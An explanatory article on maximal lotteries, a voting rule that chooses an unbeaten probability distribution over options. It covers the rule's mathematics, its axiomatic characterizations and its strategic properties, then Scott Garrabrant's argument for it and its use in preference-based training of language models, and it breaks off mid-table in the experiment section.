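# Maximal lotteries and Scott Garrabrant's proposal for aggregating preferences

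## What a maximal lottery is and where the idea came from

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over a set of options that no other distribution beats in expected majority voting. The idea comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It addresses an old problem in that field, which is that majorities can contradict one another. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and the American decision theorist Peter Fishburn named and developed it in 1984. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and coauthors later showed which axioms single out the rule, and the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant has argued for it and proposed a generalization.

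### Majority cycles

Suppose 12 voters each rank three options from best to worst.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A over B over C |
| 4 | B over C over A |
| 5 | C over A over B |

A list of everyone's rankings is called a preference profile. The majority margin of one option over another is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. For example, eight voters put A above B and four put B above A, so A beats B by 4. B beats C by 2 (seven voters to five), and C beats A by 6 (nine to three).

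An option that beats every other option one-on-one is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such votes in the eighteenth century. This profile has none because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern called a majority cycle. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers a specific alternative.

Rivest and Shen, in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, call this situation a "generalized tie" and argue that chance should settle it, as it already settles ordinary ties. In 2009, for example, two tied candidates for a council seat in Cave Creek, Arizona, drew cards from a shuffled deck. With three options in a cycle, though, the right odds are no longer obvious.

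One answer is random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite option. It produces a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over the options, which here gives 1/4 to A, 1/3 to B and 5/12 to C. These probabilities depend only on voters' first choices, so they would stay the same if the five voters in the last group swapped A and B, even though B would then beat both A and C.

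### The lottery that nothing beats

Maximal lotteries use the margins instead. The table below gives the margin of each row's option over each column's.

| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's margin | 0 | 4 | −6 |
| B's margin | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| C's margin | 6 | −2 | 0 |

The table also defines a game. Two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice, and the row player collects the margin from the column player. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and swapping their choices only flips the sign of the payoff. Rivest and Shen think of the players as two rival voting systems, each trying to name a winner that more voters prefer to the other's.

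The game is a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors. Anyone who always names the same option loses to an opponent who has noticed, so a good player mixes. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of naming A, B and C. The mixture's expected margins are:

- against A: 6c − 4b
- against B: 4a − 2c
- against C: 2b − 6a

A mixture is unbeaten only if all three are at least zero. The first condition gives c ≥ 2b/3, the third gives 2b/3 ≥ 2a, and the second gives 2a ≥ c, so c ≥ 2b/3 ≥ 2a ≥ c. Since this chain starts and ends with c, all three quantities are equal, which means c = 2a and b = 3a. The probabilities sum to 1, so the only maximal lottery picks A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/3.

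The mixture's expected margin is zero against every option. Against A, B's loss by 4 with probability 1/2 offsets C's win by 6 with probability 1/3. Against B, A's win by 4 with probability 1/6 offsets C's loss by 2 with probability 1/3. Against C, A's loss by 6 with probability 1/6 offsets B's win by 2 with probability 1/2.

B gets half the probability even though only four voters rank it first. This is because C's win over A is the largest in the table, which makes C a tempting choice in the game, and B is the only option that beats C. In any three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which here is 2 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C.

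The random-dictatorship lottery does worse in this game. Naming C every time beats it by 5/6 of a vote on average (6 × 1/4 from meeting A, minus 2 × 1/3 from meeting B). Maximality guarantees only that a lottery never loses on average, and here the maximal lottery ties with every other lottery on these three options, including random dictatorship.

An attraction of random dictatorship is that it gives every voter some chance of getting their preferred option. Suppose there are two options, x and y, and two of three voters prefer x. The maximal lottery picks x for certain, so the third voter has no chance of getting y, while random dictatorship picks y with probability 1/3. However, Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, calculates that the average voter gets their preferred option with probability 2/3 under the maximal lottery and only 5/9 under random dictatorship.

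*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) gives the general definition, which covers any number of options. Let M be the table of margins and let p and q be lotteries. The expected margin of p over q, written p′Mq, is the sum of p(x) × M(x, y) × q(y) over all pairs of options x and y. The lottery p is maximal if p′Mq ≥ 0 for every lottery q. Checking p against each single option is enough, because its margin against a lottery is a weighted average of its margins against single options. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery gives it probability 1.

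### Why one always exists, and how to find it

Comparing lotteries by expected margin can produce cycles. A lottery can put all its probability on one option, so the cycle among A, B and C is also a cycle among lotteries. It is therefore not obvious that an unbeaten lottery must exist.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. In a finite two-player zero-sum game where players may randomize, the most that the row player can guarantee equals the least to which the column player can hold the row player. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, derives the result from this theorem. Call the row player's guarantee v. The game is symmetric, so the column player can also guarantee v, which holds the row player to −v. By the theorem, v = −v, so v is zero. Some lottery therefore scores at least zero against every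 lottery. *Nash equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the more intuitive argument that a player who was losing on average could copy the opponent's strategy and break even.

Randomizing is essential to this argument. In the 12-voter profile the safest single option is C, and even C loses to B by 2.

There can be more than one maximal lottery. If two voters disagree about two options, every lottery is maximal. But there is only one maximal lottery if the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks any options as tied. Each margin is then odd, because it is the difference between two whole numbers with an odd sum. Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton proved in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (1997) that a game of this kind has exactly one equilibrium if all its off-diagonal payoffs are odd integers.

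The proof of uniqueness relies on the margins between different options being odd. Given two maximal lotteries, let S be the set of options that at least one of them might choose. The average of the two is also maximal, and maximal lotteries tie with each other, so both must have an expected margin of zero against every option in S. Both therefore solve the same system of linear equations, whose coefficients are the margins within S. If S had an even number of options, its margin table would have an odd determinant, because every entry off the diagonal is odd. The determinant would then be nonzero, and the only solution would be all zeros, which is not a lottery. So S has an odd number of options. Leaving out one of them gives an even table, whose determinant is nonzero, so the full system has only one solution up to scale. Since probabilities sum to 1, the two lotteries are the same.

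When the number of voters is even, there can be more than one maximal lottery. The 12-voter profile has only one, and Brandl and colleagues show that profiles with several are mathematically negligible, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change in the shares of voters restores uniqueness. But such profiles are not rare in small electorates. Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections with 100 voters and five candidates, and only 77.1% had a unique maximal lottery. For the rest, they propose using the maximal lottery with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which spreads the chances as evenly as possible.

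A maximal lottery can be found with linear programming, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities, which must be non-negative and sum to 1. Each option y adds an inequality requiring the lottery's expected margin over y to be at least zero. Ordinary software solves such systems in time that grows polynomially with the number of options.

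*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandt and Brandl, 2022) describes a way to approximate a maximal lottery without adding up any votes. An urn holds balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls, relabels the less preferred one to match the other, and puts both back. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label. With enough balls and rare enough random relabelling, the mix of labels in the urn stays close to a maximal lottery most of the time.

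With a long list of options, a maximal lottery may spread over many of them. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) proved in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* that a lottery on a bounded number of options can always come close to a maximal one. For any tolerance ε, there is a lottery on roughly π/(8ε²) options such that, on average over its draws, at most a share 1/2 + ε of voters prefer any given rival. This number doesn't depend on how many voters or options there are. It is about 40 for a tolerance of ten percentage points and about 3,900 for one point.

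Their proof draws options repeatedly from a maximal lottery and gives each draw equal weight. In zero-sum games generally, the required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of options, because each extra option is another chance for the sample to be inaccurate. With rankings, the required sample size doesn't grow with the number of options, because each voter arranges all the options along a single line, and a sample that is about right at evenly spaced points is about right everywhere in between.

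### Kreweras, Fishburn and the rediscoveries

Kreweras's text appeared in the proceedings of seminars in France and Austria in the early 1960s. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, developed the procedure in detail and gave an axiomatic justification for comparing lotteries this way. Fishburn also showed that the procedure never selects an option if there is another that every voter prefers to it.

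Researchers in other fields then rediscovered the idea. The political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover called it the "game theory procedure" in 1992. That same year, the mathematicians David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan studied optimal play in a generalized game of scissors, paper and stone. In 1993, the economists Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton studied the set of options that get positive probability, which they called the "bipartisan set" at Roger Myerson's suggestion. The computer scientists Rivest and Shen published their "GT method" in 2010 and credited Fishburn and Kreweras. Brandt recounts that machine learning researchers have since added the names "von Neumann winner" and "Nash averaging".

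In Rivest and Shen's simulated elections, the GT winner beat the plurality winner by an average of 3.0 votes in 100 and the instant-runoff winner by 1.4. Its advantage over the Schulze method, a deterministic rule that also elects Condorcet winners, was under 0.01 votes. A deterministic variant that always takes the most probable option did as well as the lottery, as the theory predicts, because a maximal lottery only ties with any option it might choose. The argument for drawing lots is that another rule can beat a deterministic one. In the 12-voter profile, for example, the variant always elects B, and a rule that elects A beats it by 4.

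### Counting wins or counting margins

These authors described slightly different versions of the rule. Kreweras, Felsenthal and Machover, Fisher and Ryan, and Laffond and colleagues in 1993 counted only which option wins each pair, replacing every positive margin with 1 and every negative one with −1. Rivest and Shen used the margins themselves. Fishburn's definition allowed both. In the 12-voter profile, the win-only version is ordinary rock-paper-scissors and gives each option probability 1/3, whatever the size of the majorities.

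*An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, shows how ignoring the size of the majorities can be a drawback. Of 100 voters, 49 rank c over a over b, 48 rank a over b over c, and 3 rank b over c over a. The majorities form a cycle, so the win-only version elects b with probability 1/3, although 97 voters prefer a to b. The margin version elects b with probability 0.04 and c with probability 0.94. However, the win-only version needs less information, and a single voter can seldom change its outcome. "Maximal lottery" now usually refers to the margin version, and the axiomatic results of Brandl, Brandt and coauthors are about that version.

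### How often the rule randomizes

With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, a maximal lottery picks at random only when there is no Condorcet winner. How often that happens depends on the number of options and on how preferences are distributed. To compare the two versions, Brandl and colleagues generated 100,000 random profiles for each combination of sizes. The table gives the share in which the rule picked one option with certainty.

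| Options | 5 voters | 51 voters | 501 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| 11 | 57.7% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 21 | 41.7% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

Even with 21 options and 501 voters, the margin version gave positive probability to only 2.87 options on average, and the win-only version to 3.18. These figures come from a model that ignores which voter holds which ranking and treats all the resulting profiles as equally likely. Real preferences have more structure, and models of this type are known to produce too few Condorcet winners, so the table probably overstates how often the rule would randomize in practice. A spatial model of the kind political scientists use, where voters prefer nearby options, gave a Condorcet winner in 98% of cases with three options and 15 voters, and in 59% with 50 options. A review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 concluded that majority cycles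 are possible but probably not widespread. Random dictatorship, by contrast, randomizes whenever two voters have different favourites.

How much this matters depends on the decision. In their 2015 paper, Brandl and colleagues concede that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial. They consider lotteries better suited to small, repeated group decisions, such as where coworkers eat lunch, because luck evens out over many draws. The probabilities can also serve as shares of something divisible, such as time or a budget, in which case no draw is needed.

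## Which axioms single out the rule, and how it treats abstention and manipulation

The minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, but not that a group should use one. To defend a rule, social choice theorists usually state axioms, general conditions that a good rule should meet, and prove that no other rule meets them all. The main axioms for maximal lotteries concern merging electorates and adding near-copies of an option.

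### Merged electorates and near-copies

Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates both choose a lottery, their union chooses it too. Suppose the 12 voters of the earlier example live in one town, which chooses A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If a neighbouring town chooses the same lottery, the two towns must also choose it when they vote together. Otherwise, an official could change the result by deciding whether to split the electorate.

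Cloning-consistency requires that adding near-copies of an option, which every voter ranks next to each other, leave the probabilities of all the other options unchanged. For example, suppose two versions of B, B1 and B2, replace B on all 12 ballots. A must keep its 1/6 and C its 1/3, which leaves 1/2 for B1 and B2 together.

Composition-consistency also requires copies to share their probability as they would in an election among themselves. If eight of the 12 voters prefer B1 to B2, B1 would win a vote between the two, so a maximal lottery gives it the whole 1/2. If three copies form an evenly balanced majority cycle, each gets 1/6.

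A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner for certain whenever there is one.

### The conflict among deterministic rules

In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each option points for its position on every ballot. Rules of this kind satisfy population-consistency, but they can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule, even one that may declare ties, satisfies both population-consistency and Condorcet-consistency. An example with nine voters is enough to show why the two conflict.

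| Electorate | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | A over B over C |
| First | 2 | B over C over A |
| First | 2 | C over A over B |
| Second | 2 | A over C over B |
| Second | 1 | C over A over B |

The first electorate is a perfectly balanced cycle. Suppose A is among the rule's winners there, relabeling the options if necessary. In the second electorate A is the Condorcet winner, so both electorates choose A, and population-consistency requires the union to choose A as well. But in the union C beats both A and B by five votes to four, so Condorcet-consistency requires choosing only C. According to Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, this conflict requires at least nine voters when there are three options.

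Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict because they represent A tying for first and A winning outright as different lotteries. The first electorate's lottery gives each option probability 1/3, and the second's gives A probability 1. Population-consistency restricts the union's choice only when both electorates choose the same lottery, so it does not apply here.

In their 2015 paper on consistency, Brandl and colleagues proved a similar result about copies. No deterministic rule with rare ties satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Their proof builds six profiles of three options in which symmetry and composition-consistency force a tie that includes A and B. Population-consistency extends this tie to every mixture of the six profiles. These mixtures fill a region of the space of profiles, so ties are not rare. A rule that excludes an option only when all voters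 prefer the same other option to it satisfies both axioms, but it seldom picks a single winner.

### Two sets of axioms that only maximal lotteries satisfy

With lotteries, the two consistency axioms are compatible, and Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both.

Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency. Let M and N be the margin tables of two electorates, and let p be maximal in both, so that p′Mq ≥ 0 and p′Nq ≥ 0 for every lottery q. Adding the inequalities gives p′(M + N)q ≥ 0, and M + N is the margin table of the union, so p is maximal for the union too. Composition-consistency holds because copies have identical margins against every other option. Only their total probability affects the rest of the game, and the split among them is a separate game.

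The harder part is to show that no other rule qualifies. The case of two options shows how composition-consistency excludes random dictatorship. Suppose two of three voters rank A over B over C and the third ranks C over B over A. B is next to both A and C on every ballot, so either A and B or B and C can be treated as copies. Let λ be the probability that the rule gives to an option that leads a two-option vote by two to one. If B and C are treated as copies, A faces one rival and gets λ. If A and B are treated as copies, the pair gets λ against C, and A gets a share λ of that, which is λ². The two results must be equal, so λ is 0 or 1. Random dictatorship has λ = 2/3, so it fails. Population-consistency and unanimity exclude λ = 0, which would give the win to the minority, so only majority rule remains.

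For more options, Brandl and colleagues suppose that some rule satisfies the axioms but returns a lottery that isn't maximal. By relabelling options, adding copies and merging electorates, they turn this one case into a region of profiles where the rule returns an even lottery over the same two or more options. This region surrounds the profile in which all rankings are equally common. They also show that, close to that profile, the rule must choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. Part of the region has a Condorcet winner, so the rule returns at least two different lotteries throughout that part, which contradicts the assumption that ties are rare.

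Population-consistency is needed too. A rule that cubes every margin before solving the game satisfies composition-consistency but can fail population-consistency with four options. In one example, A, B and C form a cycle with margins of 2 in each of two electorates, and their margins against a fourth option D are as follows.

| | A against D | B against D | C against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First electorate | 4 | −2 | −2 |
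| Second electorate | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Union | 2 | 2 | −4 |

In each electorate, the cubed margins against D are 64, −8 and −8 in some order, so the even lottery on A, B and C beats D, and the cubed rule chooses it. But in the union the cubed margins are 8, 8 and −64, so the even lottery loses to D. With the original margins, the even lottery ties with D in all three cases.

In a second characterization, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies population-consistency, cloning-consistency and Condorcet-consistency. Random dictatorship fails only Condorcet-consistency. The cubed rule fails only population-consistency. A hybrid that uses cubed margins when there are exactly three options, and ordinary margins otherwise, fails only cloning-consistency.

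These theorems also rest on less conspicuous assumptions. A rule may return several lotteries, but only for a negligible set of profiles (decisiveness). If two lotteries are acceptable, so is any mixture of them (convexity). The result must not jump arbitrarily when the shares of voters change slightly (continuity). If everyone prefers one of two options, that option wins (unanimity). Without decisiveness, the other axioms would allow a rule that returns every lottery over options that are not unanimously beaten.

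The original proof treats a profile as a list of shares, with no individual voters. Brandl and Brandt extend the results to electorates with a finite number of voters. They add the assumption that multiplying the whole electorate changes nothing, and they replace decisiveness with the condition that one extra voter can always break a tie between lotteries. They also weaken continuity and unanimity, and allow irrational probabilities. Their version of the second characterization still needs a restriction to rational numbers.

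Their note also shows that the theorem needs convexity, since a rule that returns only the maximal lotteries whose probabilities are rational numbers meets every other condition. The theorem also needs an unlimited supply of possible options. If the number of possible options is finite and at least five, some rules satisfy both consistency axioms but sometimes return lotteries that are only approximately maximal.

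### Voting and staying home

Participation requires that no voter get a worse result by voting than by staying home. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule violates it, a problem known as the no-show paradox. Whether a rule that returns lotteries satisfies participation depends on what counts as a worse lottery.

A voter with pairwise comparison (PC) preferences prefers lottery p to lottery q if p is more likely than q to yield the option they rank higher, regardless of how much better that option is. Unlike expected-utility preferences, these preferences can be intransitive. Suppose a voter ranks A over B over C over D. The voter is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and D, and also between that coin toss and one between B and C, but prefers B for certain to the coin toss between B and C.

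Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, proved that maximal lotteries satisfy participation under PC preferences. Let M be the margin table without the voter, and let V be the voter's own table, with 1 where the voter prefers the row's option and −1 where the voter prefers the column's. Let p be the maximal lottery if the voter takes part and r the one if the voter stays home. Since each is maximal in its own electorate,

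- p′(M + V)r ≥ 0
- r′Mp ≥ 0

Margins change sign when the two sides swap places, so r′Mp = −p′Mr, and adding the inequalities cancels M and leaves p′Vr ≥ 0. Here p′Vr is the probability that p gives the voter the better draw minus the probability that r does, so the voter does not prefer staying home. The same argument works for a group if V is the sum of its members' tables, so abstaining together cannot benefit all of them.

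The converse nearly holds. A rule must return maximal lotteries if it is Condorcet-consistent, satisfies this group form of participation, and gives the same result when every voter is copied the same number of times.

Scott Garrabrant's version of participation requires that voting not lower a voter's expected utility. Maximal lotteries fail this version. The following example is a new calculation, not a published result. If one voter who ranks A over B over C joins the 12-voter profile, A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 5. The new voter's utilities are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C.

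| | A | B | C | New voter's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter stays home | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.617 |
| Voter takes part | 3/13 | 5/13 | 5/13 | 0.577 |

Voting raises the probability of the voter's favourite, but it also moves probability from their second choice, B, to their worst option. The voter loses by voting if their utility for B is above 5/9 and gains if it is below. Under PC preferences the voter is indifferent between the two lotteries, since each gives the better draw with probability 25/78, so the PC version of participation holds.

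Other randomized rules share this weakness. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) reports that the no-show paradox persists for randomized rules if voting must never hurt a voter under any utilities that fit their ranking. Maximal lotteries satisfy a weaker requirement, that no group can make every member better off under all such utilities by abstaining.

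A voter might also want voting to strictly improve the outcome for them whenever that is possible. Random dictatorship provides this because each additional ballot might be the one drawn, but maximal lotteries don't, since a single voter often cannot change who the Condorcet winner is.

### Efficiency

A lottery is efficient if no other lottery makes some voter better off and nobody worse off. Maximal lotteries are efficient under PC preferences. If a lottery q were at least as good as a lottery p for every voter and better for at least one, adding up the voters' comparisons would give q a positive expected margin over p, so p would not be maximal.

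Random dictatorship fails this test. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, three voters rank A over B over C, one ranks B over A over C, and one ranks C over A over B. Random dictatorship gives A probability 3/5 and B and C 1/5 each. The first three voters would rather have A for certain than this lottery. The other two are indifferent, because a draw from the lottery is as likely to be better than A as to be worse.

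The win-only version of maximal lotteries can be inefficient even by a more lenient standard. In their comparison of the two versions, Brandl and colleagues describe an example with five voters and nine options where it returns an even lottery over all nine. Moving the probability from three certain options to three others would raise every voter's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with their rankings. They proved that the version with ordinary margins is the only maximal lottery rule that always avoids this inefficiency. However, they found no such failure of the win-only version in millions of simulated profiles.

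### Strategic voting

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only randomized rule that treats voters equally, lets every option win with certainty under some set of ballots, and is strategyproof for all expected-utility preferences. Random dictatorship draws one voter at random and elects that voter's top-ranked option, so voters have no reason to lie. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2024) point out in *Relaxed notions of Condorcet-consistency and efficiency for strategyproof social decision schemes* that Gibbard's result implies no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof in this sense.

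A five-voter example from Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong shows how a voter can manipulate maximal lotteries. Two voters rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and one ranks C over A over B. The maximal lottery gives A probability 3/5 and B and C 1/5 each. If one of the voters who rank B first instead reports C over A over B, the probabilities of A and C swap. This voter is better off whatever their utilities are, because their favourite keeps its 1/5 and 2/5 of the probability moves from their worst option to their middle one.

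This profile has no Condorcet winner. When a profile does have one, no single voter with PC preferences can gain by lying, even if the lie creates a cycle. Rémi Peyre proved this for the win-only version in 2013, as did Hoang's *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System* (2017). Brandl and colleagues proved it for all maximal lottery rules.

The proof for the margin version resembles the one for participation. Let X be the Condorcet winner, M the honest margin table, V the voter's honest comparisons, W those on the false ballot, and q the lottery that results from the lie. Since q is maximal for the false ballots, q′(M − V + W)X ≥ 0, so q′VX ≤ q′MX + q′WX. Let s be the probability that q picks something other than X. Then q′MX is at most −s, because X beats every other option by at least one vote, and q′WX is at most s, because a single ballot adds at most one vote to any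 margin. So q′VX ≤ 0, and the voter does not prefer q to X.

This protection covers only single voters, and Hoang proved that no rule that selects Condorcet winners can prevent manipulation by groups. The protection also depends on PC preferences, as another new calculation shows. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C, B over A over C, and C over B over A. B is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter reports A over C over B, the majorities form a balanced cycle and each option gets probability 1/3. With utilities of 1, 0.3 and 0 for A, B and C, the lie raises this voter's expected utility from 0.3 to about 0.43.

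Without a Condorcet winner, manipulation is usually possible. Brandl and colleagues proved that if every option loses to some other option and every possible ranking appears on at least one ballot, some voter can manipulate the margin version. In their simulations, the share of manipulable profiles quickly approached the share with no Condorcet winner as the number of voters grew. The win-only version could be manipulated less often.

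Brandt and colleagues proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof under PC preferences if there are at least four options and an odd number of voters, at least five. Their proof uses two five-voter profiles that have no Condorcet winner and differ in only one ballot. Each is one ballot away from several profiles with a Condorcet winner. To rule out profitable lies between each profile and these neighbours, a rule must choose among A, B and D with equal probability in the first profile, and among A, B and C with equal probability in the second. The voter whose ballot differs ranks C last, so in the second profile this voter gains by submitting the ballot from the first.

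With only three options and an odd number of voters, choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise giving each option probability 1/3, is strategyproof under PC preferences. But *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) shows that with at least four options and five, seven, or at least nine voters, Condorcet-consistent rules are manipulable even if all voters attach the same known utilities to their first choice, second choice and so on.

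### When more support lowers an option's chances

A rule is monotonic if moving an option up on a ballot, with no other change, never lowers its probability. Maximal lotteries are not monotonic, as another new calculation shows. Suppose two voters join the 12-voter profile, one who ranks B over A over C and one who ranks C over A over B. Their ballots are opposites, so the margins stay the same and A keeps its probability of 1/6. If the first of these voters then moves A above B, A's margin over B rises from 4 to 6, and A's probability falls to 1/7.

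This happens because A's larger win over B lowers B's probability from 1/2 to 3/7, which helps C, the option that B beats. C's probability rises from 1/3 to 3/7. The failure cannot make a Condorcet winner lose, because an option that already beats every other still does so when it gains support.

A new option can also help an existing one. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example with three voters, two of whom prefer one option to another, so the less popular option has no chance of winning. Adding a third option that completes a balanced cycle raises the less popular option's probability from 0 to 1/3. If an option with no chance of winning is removed, the same lottery can still be used, because a lottery that was unbeaten by all the options is still unbeaten by those that remain.

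## Garrabrant's case for the rule and its use for aggregating values in AI

### Giving up the certain winner

Garrabrant made his case for maximal lotteries in four LessWrong posts dated 17 October 2022. He defines a voting system as a function that takes a distribution of utility functions over candidates and returns a distribution over candidates. He says voting theorists usually add four assumptions: there are finitely many candidates, only voters' rankings matter, one candidate wins for certain, and the electorate is a finite list of equally weighted voters. He keeps the first two, drops the third and considers the fourth unimportant.

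The third assumption forces a choice between Condorcet-consistency and population-consistency. Garrabrant says most theorists keep Condorcet-consistency and give up population-consistency. He thinks this is a bigger sacrifice than it seems, because almost every seriously proposed rule that fails population-consistency also fails participation. He proposes allowing lotteries instead, and cites the theorem of Brandl and colleagues that singles out maximal lotteries. He adds that the rule would seldom have to choose at random, since a Condorcet winner still wins for certain. He also lists participation among the rule's merits, although maximal lotteries fail his expected-utility version of it.

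Garrabrant proposed a voting system, and he does not apply it to AI in the posts. The only application he describes is a joke about US presidential elections, in which the two parties would play the zero-sum game by nominating the most electable candidates.

### Should 51% win always, or 51% of the time?

Garrabrant does not claim that maximal lotteries are always better than random dictatorship. To choose between them, he suggests considering an election with two candidates in which 51% of voters prefer one of them. Someone who thinks that candidate should win for certain should lean towards maximal lotteries, while someone who thinks the candidate should win with probability 51% should lean towards random dictatorship.

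Garrabrant connects the test to war by supposing that voting replaces fighting and that each side's votes are proportional to the resources it could bring to a war. Maximal lotteries imitate the result of the war if the side with more resources would be certain to win, while random dictatorship imitates it if each side's chance of winning would be proportional to its resources.

He also argues that maximal lotteries are more robust to a few bad actors. If one voter in a thousand wants a terrible candidate, random dictatorship elects that candidate with probability 1/1,000. A maximal lottery never elects a candidate who loses to every other one, because it ties on average with each candidate it might choose, and a lottery that included this candidate alongside others would beat that candidate on average. This protection holds only while the bad actors are a minority.

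Garrabrant guesses, without having checked, that maximal lotteries also give higher average utility than random dictatorship when utilities are random. With two candidates, however, random dictatorship does better on average if a 49% minority cares much more than the 51% majority, because it sometimes elects the candidate with the higher total utility and the maximal lottery never does.

As a compromise, a reader suggested drawing a random sample of voters and computing the maximal lottery for the sample alone. A sample of one is random dictatorship, and a very large sample nearly always gives the same result as the full electorate. The reader wanted a 75% majority to win 95% of the time, and a sample of nine voters achieves this. With the same sample size, a 51% majority wins about 52.5% of the time, so the method is not Condorcet-consistent.

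### Multiplying utilities

In November 2022 Garrabrant began a series on what he calls geometric rationality, which combines values by maximizing the product of people's utilities instead of their sum. John Nash had proposed the same rule for bargaining in 1950, and economists call the product Nash welfare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option that gives everybody a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first option has the larger product.

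The title of the first post in the series, *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, fits a property of the rule. Each person's utility can be rescaled so that the lottery with the highest product of utilities gives everyone exactly 1. On this scale no other lottery has a higher sum, so none can give everyone more than 1. The same lottery therefore maximizes both the sum of utilities and the utility of the worst-off person.

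In the two-candidate test, maximizing the product gives the same result as random dictatorship. Let each voter's utility be 1 for their preferred candidate and 0 for the other. If the more popular candidate wins with probability p, the geometric mean of the voters' utilities is p^0.51 × (1 − p)^0.49, which is highest at p = 0.51. However, the product depends on the sizes of utilities and on where each person's zero lies, whereas a maximal lottery needs only rankings.

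### Training a language model towards a maximal lottery

Other researchers connected the rule to AI. After a language model's initial training, developers commonly adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that gives each response a score. The scores are based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response y to response z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

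RLHF combines people's preferences into a single score for each response, even when people disagree. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, RLHF ranks responses as Borda's rule does, by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking can go against a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so RLHF ranks red first although three of the five people like blue best.

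In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative that doesn't use scores, called Nash learning from human feedback. A model learns to predict P(y, z), the share of people who prefer response y to response z. The language model then plays a game against a rival in which both respond to the same prompt, and the goal is to produce the response that people prefer.

The equilibrium of this game is a maximal lottery over responses. Expressed as a share, the majority margin of y over z is M(y, z) = 2P(y, z) − 1. If the two players draw their responses from distributions p and q, the first player wins with probability 1/2 + p′Mq/2. Since the game is symmetric, an equilibrium strategy p wins at least half the time against any q, so p′Mq ≥ 0 for every q, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the result still holds if some people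 are indifferent, as long as they choose between the two responses at random.

In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this changes the result. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives the formula for the new equilibrium. The probability of response y is proportional to

q₀(y) × exp(R(y)/τ),

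where q₀(y) is its probability in the original model, R(y) is its chance of beating a response drawn from the equilibrium itself, and τ is the strength of the penalty. As τ approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches a maximal lottery.

The two-candidate test shows how much the penalty matters. Suppose 51% of people prefer the first of two responses, and the original model produces each half the time. The formula gives the first response a probability of 52.5% if τ is 0.1, 73% if τ is 0.01, and over 99.9% if τ is 0.001. If the original model produced the first response only 10% of the time, its probability at τ = 0.01 would be 23%. A regularized model can therefore produce the less popular response more often because the original model did.

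Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2b, a small language model from Google. They asked it for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from a made-up population. They trained one copy with RLHF and another with self-play preference optimization, a relative of Nash learning. The table shows the colour each copy chose after training.

| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
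|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
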